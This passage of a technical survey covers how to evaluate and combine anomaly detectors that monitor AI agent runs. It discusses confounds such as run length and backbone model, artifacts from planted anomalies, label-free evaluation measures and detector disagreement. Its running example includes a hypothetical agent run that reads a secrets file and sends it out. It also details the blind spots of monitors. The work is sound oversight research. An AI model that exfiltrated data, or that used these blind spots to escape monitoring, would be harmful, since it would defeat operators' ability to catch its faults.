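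An unsupervised detector doesn't use these failure rates, but it may well give high scores to runs from whichever backbone is rarest in its reference set. This helps if that backbone is also the weakest. But if the operator has just switched some agents to a better model, the detector will tend to flag the runs most likely to succeed.

A detector may also work well on one backbone and badly on another. When Ma and colleagues split their test set by backbone, failures were generally easiest to detect in runs by DeepSeek-R1 and hardest in runs by the GPT models. The largest gap in ROC-AUC between backbones was close to 0.38, for a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model given three normal and three anomalous examples. (The paper's later discussion gives the spread as up to 0.30.) This detector's overall ROC-AUC of 0.63 is a poor guide to how it would perform for an operator who uses only one of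 these backbones. Most detectors trained on labelled anomalies varied much less.

In tests of customer-service agents, the customer is often a language model too. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o in this role with Qwen2.5-32B, a model they could run themselves, and kept the agent's settings the same. The table shows the ROC-AUC of two detectors, one that uses the text of the agent's messages and one that uses the agent's activations.

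| Simulated customer | Runs | Successful runs | Text | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 165 | 21 | 0.805 | 0.781 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 150 | 13 | 0.547 | 0.810 |

The text detector looks slightly better than the activation detector when GPT-4o plays the customer, but it is barely better than guessing when Qwen does. The text detector doesn't read the customer's messages, so the customer can affect its scores only by changing what the agent writes in reply.

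These figures are rough because there were few successful runs. The low figure is probably not due to chance, since the text detector also scored only 0.551 on the larger set of 660 runs described earlier, which also used Qwen as the customer. No larger set of runs backs up the 0.805. The mix of tasks matters too, since the text detector reached 0.745 with Qwen on airline tasks alone.

Researchers can check for both confounds by reporting the ROC-AUC separately for each backbone and repeating the test with a different simulated customer. Even if the result holds for both simulated customers, it may not hold in deployment, because real customers may write differently from either model.

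Changing the agent can also make a reference set outdated. When Naagarajan and Streif made the agent choose its words more randomly, using the same model, the activation detector's ROC-AUC on airline tasks fell from 0.818 to 0.793. Refitting the detector on successful runs with the new setting raised it to 0.814. These differences are small, but replacing the model is a much bigger change. The detector uses 4,096 activations per step for the small Llama model and 3,584 for a small Qwen model, so it can't compare runs from one with a reference set from the other. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that each deployment needs its own reference set and regular checks.

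### Planted anomalies

Planting anomalies in normal data avoids differences in source or backbone, because the good and bad examples share the same origin. But the planting can leave traces that identify the bad examples.

*Unsupervised Graph Outlier Detection* (2022) describes the usual way to plant structural outliers in a large graph, such as a network of papers that cite each other. The researcher picks 15 random nodes, connects each to all the others, and repeats this until there are enough outliers. The group is considered abnormal because its nodes are unrelated but tightly connected. But each chosen node also gains up to 14 edges, so a node that had three neighbours may now have 17. A program can find many of these nodes just by counting edges, which the paper calls a serious data leak.

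This leak can also make a more complex detector look good. Part of DOMINANT's score is its error in rebuilding a node's edges. Suppose it assigns 0.5 instead of 1 to every real edge and correctly assigns 0 to every missing edge. The error for a node with k edges is then 0.5√k, or 0.87 for three edges and 2.06 for 17. The planted nodes score higher even though DOMINANT rebuilds each of their edges as well as any other.

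Attributes can leak in a similar way. A common method picks a node, draws several others at random, and copies the attributes of whichever is most different from it. If x is the original list of attributes and y is a candidate, the squared distance between them is

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y.

Suppose the attributes record which words a paper contains, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. If two papers share no words, x·y is 0 and the squared distance is the total number of words in both. For a paper with 5 words and candidates with 5, 10 and 40, the squared distances are 10, 15 and 45. The method picks the candidate with 40 words, so the planted outliers tend to contain unusually many words, and counting words is enough to find many of them.

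The same thing could easily happen with agent runs. A plain chain of steps, such as run N, always has one fewer edge than steps. If a researcher plants anomalies by adding or deleting one hand-off edge, a program can find every altered run by subtracting the number of edges from the number of steps. Skynet uses such altered copies only for training, but they would make a poor test set.

Before running any detector, a researcher can score the planted and normal examples by simple measures such as the number of edges per node and the size of the attributes. If any one of these measures has a ROC-AUC well away from 0.5, the planting has left an artifact. Deleting an ordinary edge for every planted one, or copying only attributes of similar size, may remove it. This check can find only the artifacts that the researcher thought to measure.

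Testing on anomalies that nobody planted is therefore also useful. *BOND* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for finding unusual nodes without labels, tested 14 methods on nine real data sets. It reported results for two types of planted outlier separately from results for natural outliers, so that success at finding planted outliers isn't mistaken for success at finding natural ones.

### Ordinary classes relabelled as anomalies

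Naturally occurring anomalies are scarce, so researchers often relabel classification datasets, treating one class as normal and keeping only a few examples of another as outliers. In *On Using Classification Datasets to Evaluate Graph Outlier Detection*, Zhao and Akoglu (2023) found that a detector with a high ROC-AUC when one class is the outlier may do worse than guessing when the classes swap roles.

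Such a flip can occur when one class varies more than the other. Suppose a customer-service agent handles password resets and refunds. The resets all follow nearly the same path, while the refunds vary in every direction around the same average. A detector scores each run by its distance from the average, which has little to do with which class is rare. Every reset scores between 0 and 1, and every refund scores between 3 and 6. The ROC-AUC is 1 if the refunds are the outliers, but 0 if the resets are, because the outliers then have the lowest scores.

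The practice is still common. *Learning to Explore* (2026) treats the smaller class as anomalous in some of its tests, which use data sets from sources such as Tox21, a chemical toxicity challenge. In *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (2026), an audit of graph anomaly detectors, the anomalies in one large citation network are papers from particular publication venues. Each venue has between 129 and 199 of the network's 736,389 papers. These papers are rare, but appearing in a small venue doesn't make a paper abnormal in a way that would matter to its readers.

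Relabelled data can still show whether a detector finds a rare group, as long as researchers swap the classes and report both results. The same applies to agent runs labelled as successes and failures. If an agent's successful runs all look alike and its failures vary, a detector fitted on the successes may reach a high ROC-AUC just by measuring variety. A researcher could test for this by fitting the detector on failures and treating a few successes as the outliers. If the successes then received lower anomaly scores than the failures, variety would explain at least part of the original result. The detector would then probably do badly on harder tasks, where an agent may succeed in many ways but often fails in the same way.

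## How can a detector be judged when no run is labelled?

Most of the checks described so far compare good runs with bad ones, so they need labels. An operator who has just attached a detector to a new agent may have a thousand traces and no labels. The operator can still test the detector, but the easiest tests give little information about whether the runs it flags are bad.

### Mass-volume and excess-mass curves

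Two measures can be used to evaluate a detector from only the data and its scores. Both assume that anomalies lie where data are sparse, so a good detector should be able to enclose most runs in a small region. For a threshold η, the region is the set of all points x with a score S(x) ≤ η.

The *mass-volume curve* gives the smallest such region that still contains a share α of the runs:

MV(α) = smallest volume of {S ≤ η} that contains at least a share α of the runs.

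The *excess-mass curve*, which Goix, Sabourin and Clémençon (2015) introduced in *On Anomaly Ranking and Excess-Mass Curves*, instead charges a price t for each unit of volume:

EM(t) = maximum over η of [share of runs in {S ≤ η} − t × volume of {S ≤ η}].

A low mass-volume curve or a high excess-mass curve counts in a detector's favour.

Suppose we describe 1,000 runs by their duration alone. 900 runs take between 2 and 8 minutes, spread evenly, and the other 100 take between 8 and 60. Detector A scores each run by how far its duration is from 5 minutes, and detector B by how far it is from 10. The range that encloses 90% of the runs is 2 to 8 minutes for A, a volume of 6, and about 2 to 18 minutes for B, a volume of 16. With a penalty of 0.02 per minute, the excess mass is 0.78 for A and 0.60 for B, so A is better on both measures.

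*How to Evaluate the Quality of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms?* (Goix, 2016) tested whether two criteria that need no labels, excess mass and mass-volume, rank detectors in the same order as ROC-AUC, which uses labels. The test ran three detectors on 12 data sets, giving 36 pairs of detectors to compare. The detectors were an isolation forest, a one-class SVM and the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbours. With clean training data, excess mass agreed with ROC-AUC on the better detector in 28 pairs (78%) and mass-volume in 27 (75%), where chance would give 50%. With anomalies left in the training data, the figures were 72% for excess mass and 75% for mass-volume.

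In one serious error, both measures ranked the one-class SVM first on a data set of diseased trees, although its ROC-AUC was 0.325, far worse than guessing, and LOF's was 0.698. Goix suggests that the diseased trees may form a cluster close to the healthy ones, which would violate both measures' assumption that anomalies lie in sparse regions. A fault that an agent makes often would have the same effect.

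The measures are also awkward to apply to execution graphs. They need continuous data, but an edge either exists or doesn't, so it has no natural volume. The volume is also hard to estimate with eight or more features. For data sets with more features, Goix repeatedly drew five at random and averaged the results, which ignores any pattern that involves more than five. Even where the measures work, a detector scores well for separating rare runs from common ones, whatever makes them rare, so Detector A could score well using only duration.

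### Separability

*Internal Evaluation of Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (Marques, Campello and colleagues, 2020) describes IREOS, an index based on the idea that an outlier should be easier to separate from the rest of the data than an ordinary item. For each item, IREOS trains a classifier to distinguish it from all the others. An isolated item can be separated with a wide margin, while an item surrounded by others has a narrow margin and needs a curved boundary.

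If p(x, γ) is the separability of item x and w(x) is a weight based on its anomaly score, then

IREOS = average over γ of [Σ p(x, γ) w(x) / Σ w(x)].

The parameter γ sets how curved the boundary may be, and averaging over several values avoids having to choose one. Suppose U has a separability of 0.9, L has 0.8 and three ordinary runs have 0.2 each. A detector that flags U and L scores 0.85, and one that flags U and an ordinary run scores 0.55. Flagging two runs at random would score 0.46 on average. Marques and colleagues correct the index for this chance level and calculate the probability that a random choice would do as well.

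Unlike mass-volume and excess mass, IREOS needs no volume, but separability still depends on the features. If one feature is the number of steps, L is easy to separate because it is long. Conversely, if an attack like U is repeated twenty times, the runs are hard to separate from each other. IREOS can allow for such clumps, but the user has to specify their maximum size.

### Stability under resampling

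Another common check is to refit the detector on random parts of the reference set and see whether it still ranks runs in the same order. If the 50 highest-scoring runs change completely each time, reviewing any particular 50 is of little use. Orthrus would fail this test on one recording, where its precision varied enormously between training runs.

Passing is much weaker evidence. A detector that scores runs by their number of steps passes perfectly, because L has 15 steps whichever runs are in the reference set, and every other long run keeps its rank too.

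A detector that looks for something relevant may give less stable scores. Suppose the detector measures the share of new edges, and three of the thousand runs in the reference set are like U. A random half of the set has a 12.5% chance of containing none of the three. A new run like U scores 3/4 against such a half and 0 against any other, so the score is unstable for the run that the operator wants to find. The step count is stable for that run only because it always gives U the same ordinary score of 5.

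*Are Outlier Detection Methods Resilient to Sampling?* (2019) found on labelled data that some detectors with low precision and recall were highly stable, while some with better precision and recall were not. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) likewise warns that a highly stable ranking of any kind isn't necessarily the most appropriate one.

### Do these measures help anyone choose a detector?

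Ma, Zhao and colleagues report the most thorough test of these measures in *The Need for Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (2023). (This is a different Ma from the one behind MAADBench.) They ran eight detectors with many different settings, 297 candidates in all, on 39 labelled data sets. For each data set, they used each measure to pick one candidate without the labels, then used the labels to check how good the pick was.

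They compared the picks with two simple policies: choosing one of the 297 candidates at random, and using an untuned isolation forest, whose performance they estimated by averaging over its 81 settings.

| How the detector was chosen | Mean average precision | Significantly better than a random choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between high and low scores (best of ten versions) | 0.354 | no |
| Excess mass | 0.322 | no |
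| IREOS | 0.335 | no |
| Consistency across settings (best of three versions) | 0.384 | yes |
| Similarity to all other candidates (best of three versions) | 0.404 | yes |
| Weighted voting (HITS) | 0.397 | yes |
| Similarity to a selected group of candidates | 0.371 | yes |
| Random choice | 0.342 | |
| Untuned isolation forest | 0.399 | yes |

The measures that score each detector on its own, including mass-volume (not in the table), did no better than a random choice. The ten versions of the gap measure failed even though Ma and colleagues supplied the true number of outliers. Such measures can easily give a bad detector a good score, since a detector that gives every item a 0 or a 1 at random has a perfect gap between its high and low scores.

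Measures based on agreement between detectors beat a random choice, although detectors that share a confound would also agree with each other. None of these measures did significantly better than the untuned isolation forest, and they require the operator to train every candidate first. IREOS was the slowest, taking more than 16 days on a data set of about 50,000 items.

Goix's results look much better than this, but ordering two quite different detectors correctly three times out of four is easier than finding one of the best among 297 candidates, many of which differ only in their settings.

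The isolation forest isn't an ideal choice either. It was about as good as the 84th best candidate on each data set, and at least one other type of detector beat it on 28 of the 39. The measures couldn't be used to find these better detectors. All the data were tables of numbers, so the results for graphs could differ, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to be better.

### Later attempts

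Ma, Zhao and colleagues had already reported the same main results in a 2021 preprint, *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*. Goswami, Challu and colleagues (2022) responded most directly in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Time-series Anomaly Detection*. They rank candidate detectors by how well they predict the data, how well they find planted anomalies and how closely their rankings of the data match those of other candidates. A candidate in place r out of N gets N − r points from each ranking, and the candidate with the most points is chosen. They report that this worked as well as choosing a detector using labels for part of the data.

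They also prove that combining more measures helps. With M measures, the chance of putting two candidates in the wrong order is at most 2 exp(−Mε²/2), where ε is a fixed number. The proof assumes that each measure is right more often than not and that the measures are pairwise independent. With agent runs, several measures could favour detectors that respond to run length, and adding more such measures wouldn't help.

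*AUCp* (2026) takes a different approach, tested on medical images. It treats every unlabelled item as abnormal, treats the training items known to be normal as normal, and calculates a ROC-AUC from these labels. The result rises with the true ROC-AUC if the good items in both groups have similar scores. With a share π of bad runs among the unlabelled ones,

pseudo-AUC = π × true AUC + (1 − π) × 0.5.

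If 5% of this month's runs are bad, a detector with a true ROC-AUC of 0.9 gets a pseudo-AUC of 0.52, and one with a true ROC-AUC of 0.7 gets 0.51. With a thousand runs in each group, chance moves either figure by about 0.013, so the operator would need far more runs to tell the two detectors apart. A change in the agent's work would also distort the comparison. If this month's requests are harder than those in the trusted runs, good runs get longer, and a detector that only counts steps gets a higher pseudo-AUC without detecting any bad runs.

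In *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, Lu and Yan (2026) measured how much published results for whole graphs depend on labels that an operator wouldn't have. A neural detector changes as it trains, and many programs keep the version that scores best on the test labels. Across the 12 detectors of one benchmark, this raised the ROC-AUC by 5.12 points out of 100 compared with keeping the last version. About half of the gain was associated with choosing the version and reporting its score on the same graphs.

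Lu and Yan also tried choosing a version of their detector without labels, by keeping the one with the lowest average score on normal graphs left out of training. They don't claim this is the best such rule. It can't be used to compare different detectors, whose scores may be on different scales, and it would favor a version that scored every graph 0, even though that version couldn't distinguish anomalous graphs from normal ones.

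*Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026) describes the problem as still open and mentions a failed earlier attempt to use artificial labels to choose detectors of anomalous sound. Until someone shows that one of these methods works on agent runs, an operator is probably better off starting with a simple detector and default settings.

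### Planting faults in real runs

An operator can also create bad runs, usually by copying real runs (ideally ones left out of the reference set) and inserting a fault into each copy. Goswami and colleagues insert nine types of anomaly into time series, one at a time, and label only the inserted part as abnormal.

A fault planted in an agent run should leave the number of steps and edges unchanged, so that a detector can't find it by counting them. For example, replacing the edit and the test run in N with a read of the secrets file and a web request gives U. Swapping the order of the edit and the test run gives a run in which the agent never tests its change.

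Editing the log by hand also leaves contradictions. If the test run is moved ahead of the code edit, the final report may still say that the edited code passed. It is better to restore the agent's environment at the chosen step, force the faulty action there, and let the agent continue in an isolated copy of its system, so that its later steps respond to the fault. Some agents will notice the fault and repair it, so the operator has to check that each run with a planted fault ends up bad.

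Lu and Yan show how to check planted anomalies. In molecules, which are graphs of atoms and bonds, they replaced six-membered rings with smaller rings and short chains while keeping the number of atoms and bonds the same. One reference method used only graph size, to test whether size revealed the change. Another counted small subgraphs, to test whether the change was detectable at all. Most of the 12 benchmark detectors missed many of the changes that these simple counts detected. Such a miss is strong evidence of a blind spot, because a simple method found the change in the same graph.

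High recall on planted faults is much weaker evidence. Overall recall averages the recall on each type of fault, weighted by how common that type is. The operator chooses how common each type is among planted faults but doesn't know how common it is among real ones. In this invented example, the detector finds planted and real faults of each type equally well.

| Fault | Recall | Share of planted faults | Share of real faults |
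|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar file or tool | 95% | 1/3 | 5% |
| Tests run before the edit | 80% | 1/3 | 15% |
| Wrong value in an ordinary step | 5% | 1/3 | 80% |
| **All faults** | | **60%** | **21%** |

The detector finds 60% of the planted faults but only 21% of the real ones. The gap could be even larger, because real faults may be subtler than planted ones of the same type, and some belong to types that nobody thought to plant. *RAMSeS* (2026) criticises Goswami and colleagues' method for assuming that synthetic anomalies resemble real ones.

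The choice of planted faults can also determine which detector scores best. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* describes a comparison in which isolation forests did well on items far from all the others, while LOF did best on items that were unusual only relative to their neighbours or in how their features combined. It is therefore more useful to report recall for each type of planted fault than as a single figure.

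Goswami and colleagues point out another flaw. The test labels all the original runs as normal, but some may already contain faults. If the detector correctly flags 20 faulty runs among 1,000 originals, the test counts them as false alarms and overstates the false positive rate.

### Reviewing a small sample

According to *Adaptive graph-based algorithms for conditional anomaly detection and semi-supervised learning* (2026), the most truthful evaluation is to have human experts judge the results, but this is so expensive that most researchers use substitutes. Having experts judge only a well-chosen sample can reduce the cost.

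Suppose a detector scores 1,000 runs and the operator reviews the 50 with the highest scores. Of these, 20 have real problems, so precision is 0.40. For this batch, that figure is exact. For future batches of similar runs, it is an estimate from a sample of n = 50, and the usual 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with p = 0.40 and z = 1.96. This gives a range of 0.28 to 0.54.

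The operator can't estimate recall from the 50 reviews alone. Recall is 1 if the other 950 runs are all good, but only 20/970, or about 0.02, if they are all bad. The operator therefore also has to review some runs that the detector didn't flag.

The sample must be random, so that each of the 950 runs has the same chance of being reviewed whatever its score. Reviewing runs 51 to 150 instead would probably find more problems, but it would miss faults that the detector scores as ordinary, such as the booking with a stale price, which might rank 900th.

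Suppose the operator reviews 100 of the 950 unflagged runs at random and finds no problems. If a share q of the 950 were bad, the chance of this would be about (1 − q)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 3%. The detector could therefore still have missed up to about 3% of the 950, or 28.5 runs. Since it caught 20 problems, its recall could be as low as 20/(20 + 28.5), or about 0.41.

| Random sample of unflagged runs | Problems that the detector may have missed | Recall |
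|---|---|---|
| None reviewed | 0 to 950 | 0.02 to 1 |
| 100 reviewed, no problems | 0 to 28 | 0.41 to 1 |
| 100 reviewed, 2 problems | 5 to 67 | 0.23 to 0.79 |
| 300 reviewed, no problems | 0 to 9 | 0.68 to 1 |

(The formula treats the 950 runs as an unlimited supply. This makes the upper limits slightly too high, especially for the larger sample.)

Finding two problems in the random sample would leave recall very uncertain. But reading those two runs may show the operator a type of fault that the detector misses, which no score could have revealed. The operator can then plant more faults of that type.

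These estimates depend on how many problems the reviewers catch. If they catch only half, runs could still have a problem rate as high as 6%, instead of 3%, when a sample of 100 looks clean. Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as a problem, as they did on OpenClawBench, so it makes sense to write down a definition before starting. The operator should also shuffle the 50 flagged runs with the 100 random ones and hide the scores, because a reviewer who knows that the detector flagged a run will probably look harder for problems in it.

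The operator can also use reviewed runs to set the threshold or choose between detectors, but then needs other reviewed runs to measure performance. Otherwise the performance figures will be too high, for the same reason as those Lu and Yan examined.

### Checking the outcome

A program can check the results of some tasks. On tau-bench, a run counts as successful if the database ends up in the right state. For the bug-fixing agent, the operator can apply the finished patch to a clean copy of the project and run tests that the agent never saw. The operator can also replay the recorded actions in a copy of the original environment to check whether they have the effects that the agent reported.

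These checks use information that isn't in the graph, so they catch some faults that graph detectors miss. The stale booking looks ordinary as a series of steps, but comparing the price paid with the price at the time of payment reveals the fault. L would pass an outcome check because it fixed the bug, and U would fail because it never edited the file.

An outcome can serve as a label, but it is available only after the run ends, which is too late to stop U from sending the secrets. Some outcomes are known much later, as when a user discovers after a week that a patch broke something else.

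The outcome check is also only a partial label. If another run reads and sends the secrets, then fixes the bug and passes every test, the check labels it as good because the project ends up in the right state. The language model that labelled OpenClawBench flagged many runs that passed their tasks' checks despite problems in the process.

Many tasks have no check for success. If the operator can check 400 of the 1,000 runs, the detector's ROC-AUC on those 400 may not hold for the other 600. Tasks with a clear result, such as fixing a bug that has a failing test, are likely to differ from open-ended ones in length, tools and difficulty. Failed runs among the 400 may also just be longer, so the operator still has to compare the detector with a baseline that ranks runs by step count.

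### An order for the checks

It makes sense to begin with the checks that cost least and can rule out a detector early.

1. **Compare the detector with a step count.** Rank the runs by anomaly score and by number of steps. If the top 50 are nearly the same in both lists, reviewing them would mostly measure how well length predicts problems. This takes minutes, and none of the stability or separability measures would reveal it.
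2. **Refit the detector on random halves of the reference set.** Investigate any detector whose top 50 changes a lot, but don't count a stable top 50 in its favour.
3. **Plant faults that keep the number of steps the same.** Report recall for each type. If the detector misses a type that the operator cares about, fix or replace it before paying for reviews.
4. **Collect outcomes for every run that has a checkable result.** Report how many runs this covers, and compare the detector with the step count again on those runs.
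5. **Review the top 50 and a random 100 of the rest, shuffled together.** Of the five steps, only this one estimates precision and recall on the real mix of problems, including those that no program can check. It is also the most expensive, so the operator should do it for the one or two detectors that are left.

The list leaves out mass-volume, excess mass and IREOS because they did no better than random choice when researchers tested them on many candidate detectors. After changing the agent's backbone model or tools, the operator should start again from step 1, since the old precision and recall were measured on the previous version of the agent.

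## What does it mean when detectors disagree?

Two detectors may both pass these checks but flag different runs. Measuring how much the two lists differ, and finding out why, helps an operator decide what to do about the disagreement.

### Measuring disagreement

*Rank correlation* compares two complete rankings. One common version, Kendall's τ, checks for every pair of runs whether both detectors put them in the same order:

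τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0, and reversed ones give −1.

*Top-k overlap* is the number of runs that are among the k highest-scoring for both detectors. If two detectors rank 1,000 runs independently and each flags its top 50, every run on one list has a 5% chance of being on the other, so the lists share 2.5 runs on average. An overlap of seven or more would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

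The two measures can conflict. Suppose detector B ranks the runs as detector A does, except that it moves the runs in places 51 to 100 above those in places 1 to 50. Only 2,500 of the 499,500 pairs change order, so τ is 0.99, but the two top-50 lists have no run in common. If the detectors instead agree completely on the top 50 but rank the other 950 independently, τ is only about 0.10, even though the operator would review the same runs. Overlap is the more useful measure if the operator can read only 50 runs.

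*Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026) examines a related problem, how different evaluation metrics rank the same six detectors. The average τ between metrics was 0.684, so two metrics put about 84% of the pairs of detectors in the same order on average. Yet the top-ranked detector differed on 63% to 84% of the data series, depending on which metrics were compared.

Most tests of agent detectors described earlier report how well each detector did, but not whether the detectors caught the same runs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* counts the overlap between its activation and text detectors on 144 failed customer-service runs. Naagarajan and Streif set each detector's threshold to flag 10% of the successful runs.

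| Failed runs | Flagged by text | Not flagged by text |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by activations | 62 | 18 |
| Not flagged by activations | 28 | 36 |

The detectors had almost the same ROC-AUC on these data (0.842 for activations and 0.857 for text) but disagreed on 46 of the 144 failures, or 32%. If they had flagged failures independently at the same rates, they would have agreed on 51% of them instead of 68%. Cohen's kappa is therefore 0.34.

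### Where disagreement comes from

Detectors define oddness differently, so run U ranks above run L by share of new edges but below it by difference in edge counts. A detector that reads text might rank both below a run that has the same five steps as N but whose edit contains code unrelated to the bug.

Detectors can also disagree because they score different units. *KAIROS* (Cheng, Lv and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that accounted for about 3,119 of 32.4 million log entries, or 0.01%. An event detector such as Kairos can flag those entries while a whole-graph detector such as Unicorn may score the graph as normal. Comparing the two requires combining the event scores into one score per graph. Using the highest score or the sum may add further disagreement, because both depend on the size of the graph.

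Detectors that receive the same input often behave alike even if their formulas differ. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to answer normally when a prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule when it contained others, then tested many detectors of the faulty behaviour. Two detectors that applied different distance measures to the models' activations had ROC-AUCs that correlated at 0.97 across data sets and model layers. For one of these detectors, the correlation was only 0.60 with a detector that used estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer. These correlations compare overall test results, so they show that the detectors did well on the same data sets but not whether they flagged the same prompts.

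Two copies of one detector can also disagree because they have different reference sets. Suppose one copy is trained only on bug fixes, while the other is also trained on runs that deploy the software, in which the agent routinely reads secrets, sends a web request and reports back. Two of U's three new edges appear in the deployment runs, so U scores 3/4 on the first copy and 1/4 on the second. This disagreement shows that U resembles a deployment, which is worrying if the user asked for a bug fix.

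A small reference set makes scores less reliable. Of the 46 disagreements in the customer-service runs, 44 were on retail tasks. The detectors disagreed on 40% of the retail failures, compared with 6% of the airline failures. The retail data had only five successful runs, and Naagarajan and Streif suspect that this caused much of the disagreement. But retail and airline tasks also differ in other ways, and the test can't separate these explanations.

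Finally, isolation forests and neural networks involve random choices, so retraining a detector can change its list. Orthrus, for example, varied in precision when retrained. Refitting each detector with several random seeds shows how much disagreement to expect from chance. If two fits of the same detector share only 30 of their top 50 runs, an overlap of 28 with another detector is weak evidence that their methods differ.

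### When agreement comes from run length

Two detectors may agree because both respond to a confound. Suppose the scores of detectors A and B each have a correlation of 0.8 with run length and are otherwise unrelated. On a scale where every variable has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, we can write them as

A = 0.8 × length + 0.6 × noise₁
B = 0.8 × length + 0.6 × noise₂.

The two noise terms are independent of each other and of length, so A and B have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the scores follow bell curves and each list contains the top 50 of 1,000 runs, the two lists share about 17 runs, nearly seven times as many as chance would give. An operator could easily mistake this overlap for independent confirmation.

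The *partial correlation* measures what remains after removing the linear effect of length:

r(A,B given length) = [r(A,B) − r(A,length) × r(B,length)] / √{[1 − r(A,length)²] × [1 − r(B,length)²]}.

The partial correlation between A and B, controlling for length, is (0.64 − 0.64)/0.36 = 0. If A and B had correlated at 0.75 instead, it would be 0.31, so they would share something besides a linear dependence on length. That could still be another confound, such as the backbone, or a curved effect of length, which the formula doesn't remove.

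Correlations this strong occur in agent runs. Zhao found correlations of up to 0.96 between the number of observed dependency edges and the number of steps. If two scores each had that correlation with the number of steps and nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.92.

Averaging such detectors strengthens the confound because their independent noise partly cancels while the effect of length does not. The average of A and B has a correlation of 0.88 with length, higher than either has alone. With ten such detectors, the correlation would be 0.97. An operator should therefore correct each score for length before combining them, unless the operator wants to find long runs.

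*Unsupervised Outlier Detection in Audit Analytics* (2025) relies on consensus among algorithms to find suspicious awards in US government spending. It picks out the two awards that its algorithms flagged most often, then checks them by averaging the scores of eight algorithms. The check reuses the algorithms that made the selection, so it can't provide independent evidence that anything is wrong with the awards.

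Agreement between two detectors can also mislead us about how many failures both missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. The same method works for detectors if they catch failures independently. In the customer-service runs, both detectors caught 62 failures, one alone caught 18, and the other alone caught 28, so the method estimates that both missed 18 × 28/62, or about 8. The true number is 36, because failures that were hard for one detector to catch tended to be hard for the other too.

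### Putting scores together

Before combining scores, the operator has to put them on one scale. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Ensembles using Item Response Theory* (2021) gives an example with seven detectors, one of which has much larger scores than the rest. If we simply averaged the scores, that detector would largely decide the ranking. *Min–max scaling* maps each detector's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1:

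scaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Another option is to standardise each detector's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Comparing ranks instead of scores avoids differences in scale.

The next table combines the share of new edges and the edge-count score for five runs: N, U, L and the ordinary runs with one and two retries. N and the run with one retry are not shown because they never come first. Rank 1 is the most unusual, and tied runs share their average rank.

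| Method | U | L | Two retries | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum without scaling | 6.75 | 10 | 4 | L |
| Average after min–max scaling | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | U |
| Maximum after scaling | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | U and L |
| Minimum after scaling | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | U |
| Average rank | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.25 | U |

The maximum ranks a run highly if any one detector gives it an extreme score, so both U and L reach the top, but so do each detector's false alarms. The minimum is high only when all the detectors give a run high scores, so L scores no higher than an ordinary run.

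Min–max scaling is sensitive to extreme runs. If we added a run with 100 retries, its edge-count score would be 200, and L's scaled score would drop from 1 to 0.05. Standardising doesn't work here because the new-edge share, like the number of web requests in the SVDD example, is the same for every normal run.

Naagarajan and Streif combined three scores, based on the agent's activations, the text of its messages and whether any tool call returned an error. They standardised each score on successful runs and added the three with equal weights. The combination had a ROC-AUC of 0.859, barely above the 0.857 of the text score alone. Tuning the weights on labelled failures raised it only to 0.862.

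Averaging detectors' scores works best when the detectors make different mistakes. *Robust Keystroke Biometric Anomaly Detection* (2016), which identifies people by how they type, notes that averaging is especially robust when the scores are independent. Suppose two detectors each have a ROC-AUC of 0.76, with bell-shaped scores. If their errors are independent, the average reaches 0.84, but if the errors correlate at 0.64, it reaches only 0.78. If one detector can't detect the problem at all, the average drops to 0.69, below the 0.76 of the good detector alone.

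*How to spot outliers* (2026) tries to prevent this kind of dilution. In its system for checking data quality, an item gets the highest alert if at least three methods flag it, whatever the weighted average. This wouldn't help U if only one detector flagged it. The paper also used labelled data to choose between averaging and voting, which an operator without labels can't do.

More elaborate methods estimate from the scores which detectors to trust. *Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus* (2026) lists 12 strategies that differ in how they do this and in whether they first filter out some items or detectors. Any rule that gives a detector more weight because others agree with it can make the results worse. If two of three detectors mostly measure length and the third detects attacks, the rule would give the third less weight.

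### Combining views of the same processes

Berrada and Cheney (2019), in *Aggregating unsupervised provenance anomaly detectors*, tested simple ways of combining detectors on DARPA recordings of four operating systems, made during two exercises of about five and eight days. Their detectors are strictly unsupervised and score individual processes rather than whole runs.

They described each process in four views: the types of event it caused, its program name, its parent's program name, and the network addresses and ports it used. They then ran two algorithms on each view. AVF adds up how common a process's attributes are, so a low total means the process is unusual. OC3 compresses the data and treats processes that compress poorly as unusual.

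The Windows recording of the first exercise contains 17,569 processes, including eight attack processes. The next table shows where OC3 ranked those eight. A dash means the process is missing from that view.

| Attack process | Events | Program | Parent | Network | Sum of scores | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 242 | 187 | – | 1 | 1 | 1,352 |
| 2 | 192 | 5,821 | 107 | 2 | 2 | 929 |
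| 3 | 73 | 119 | 164 | 85 | 18 | 11 |
| 4 | 74 | 120 | 165 | 91 | 21 | 13 |
| 5 | 75 | 121 | 166 | 92 | 22 | 14 |
| 6 | 244 | 36 | 11 | 83 | 27 | 3 |
| 7 | 27 | 172 | – | 72 | 31 | 1,322 |
| 8 | 160 | 168 | – | 77 | 115 | 1,348 |

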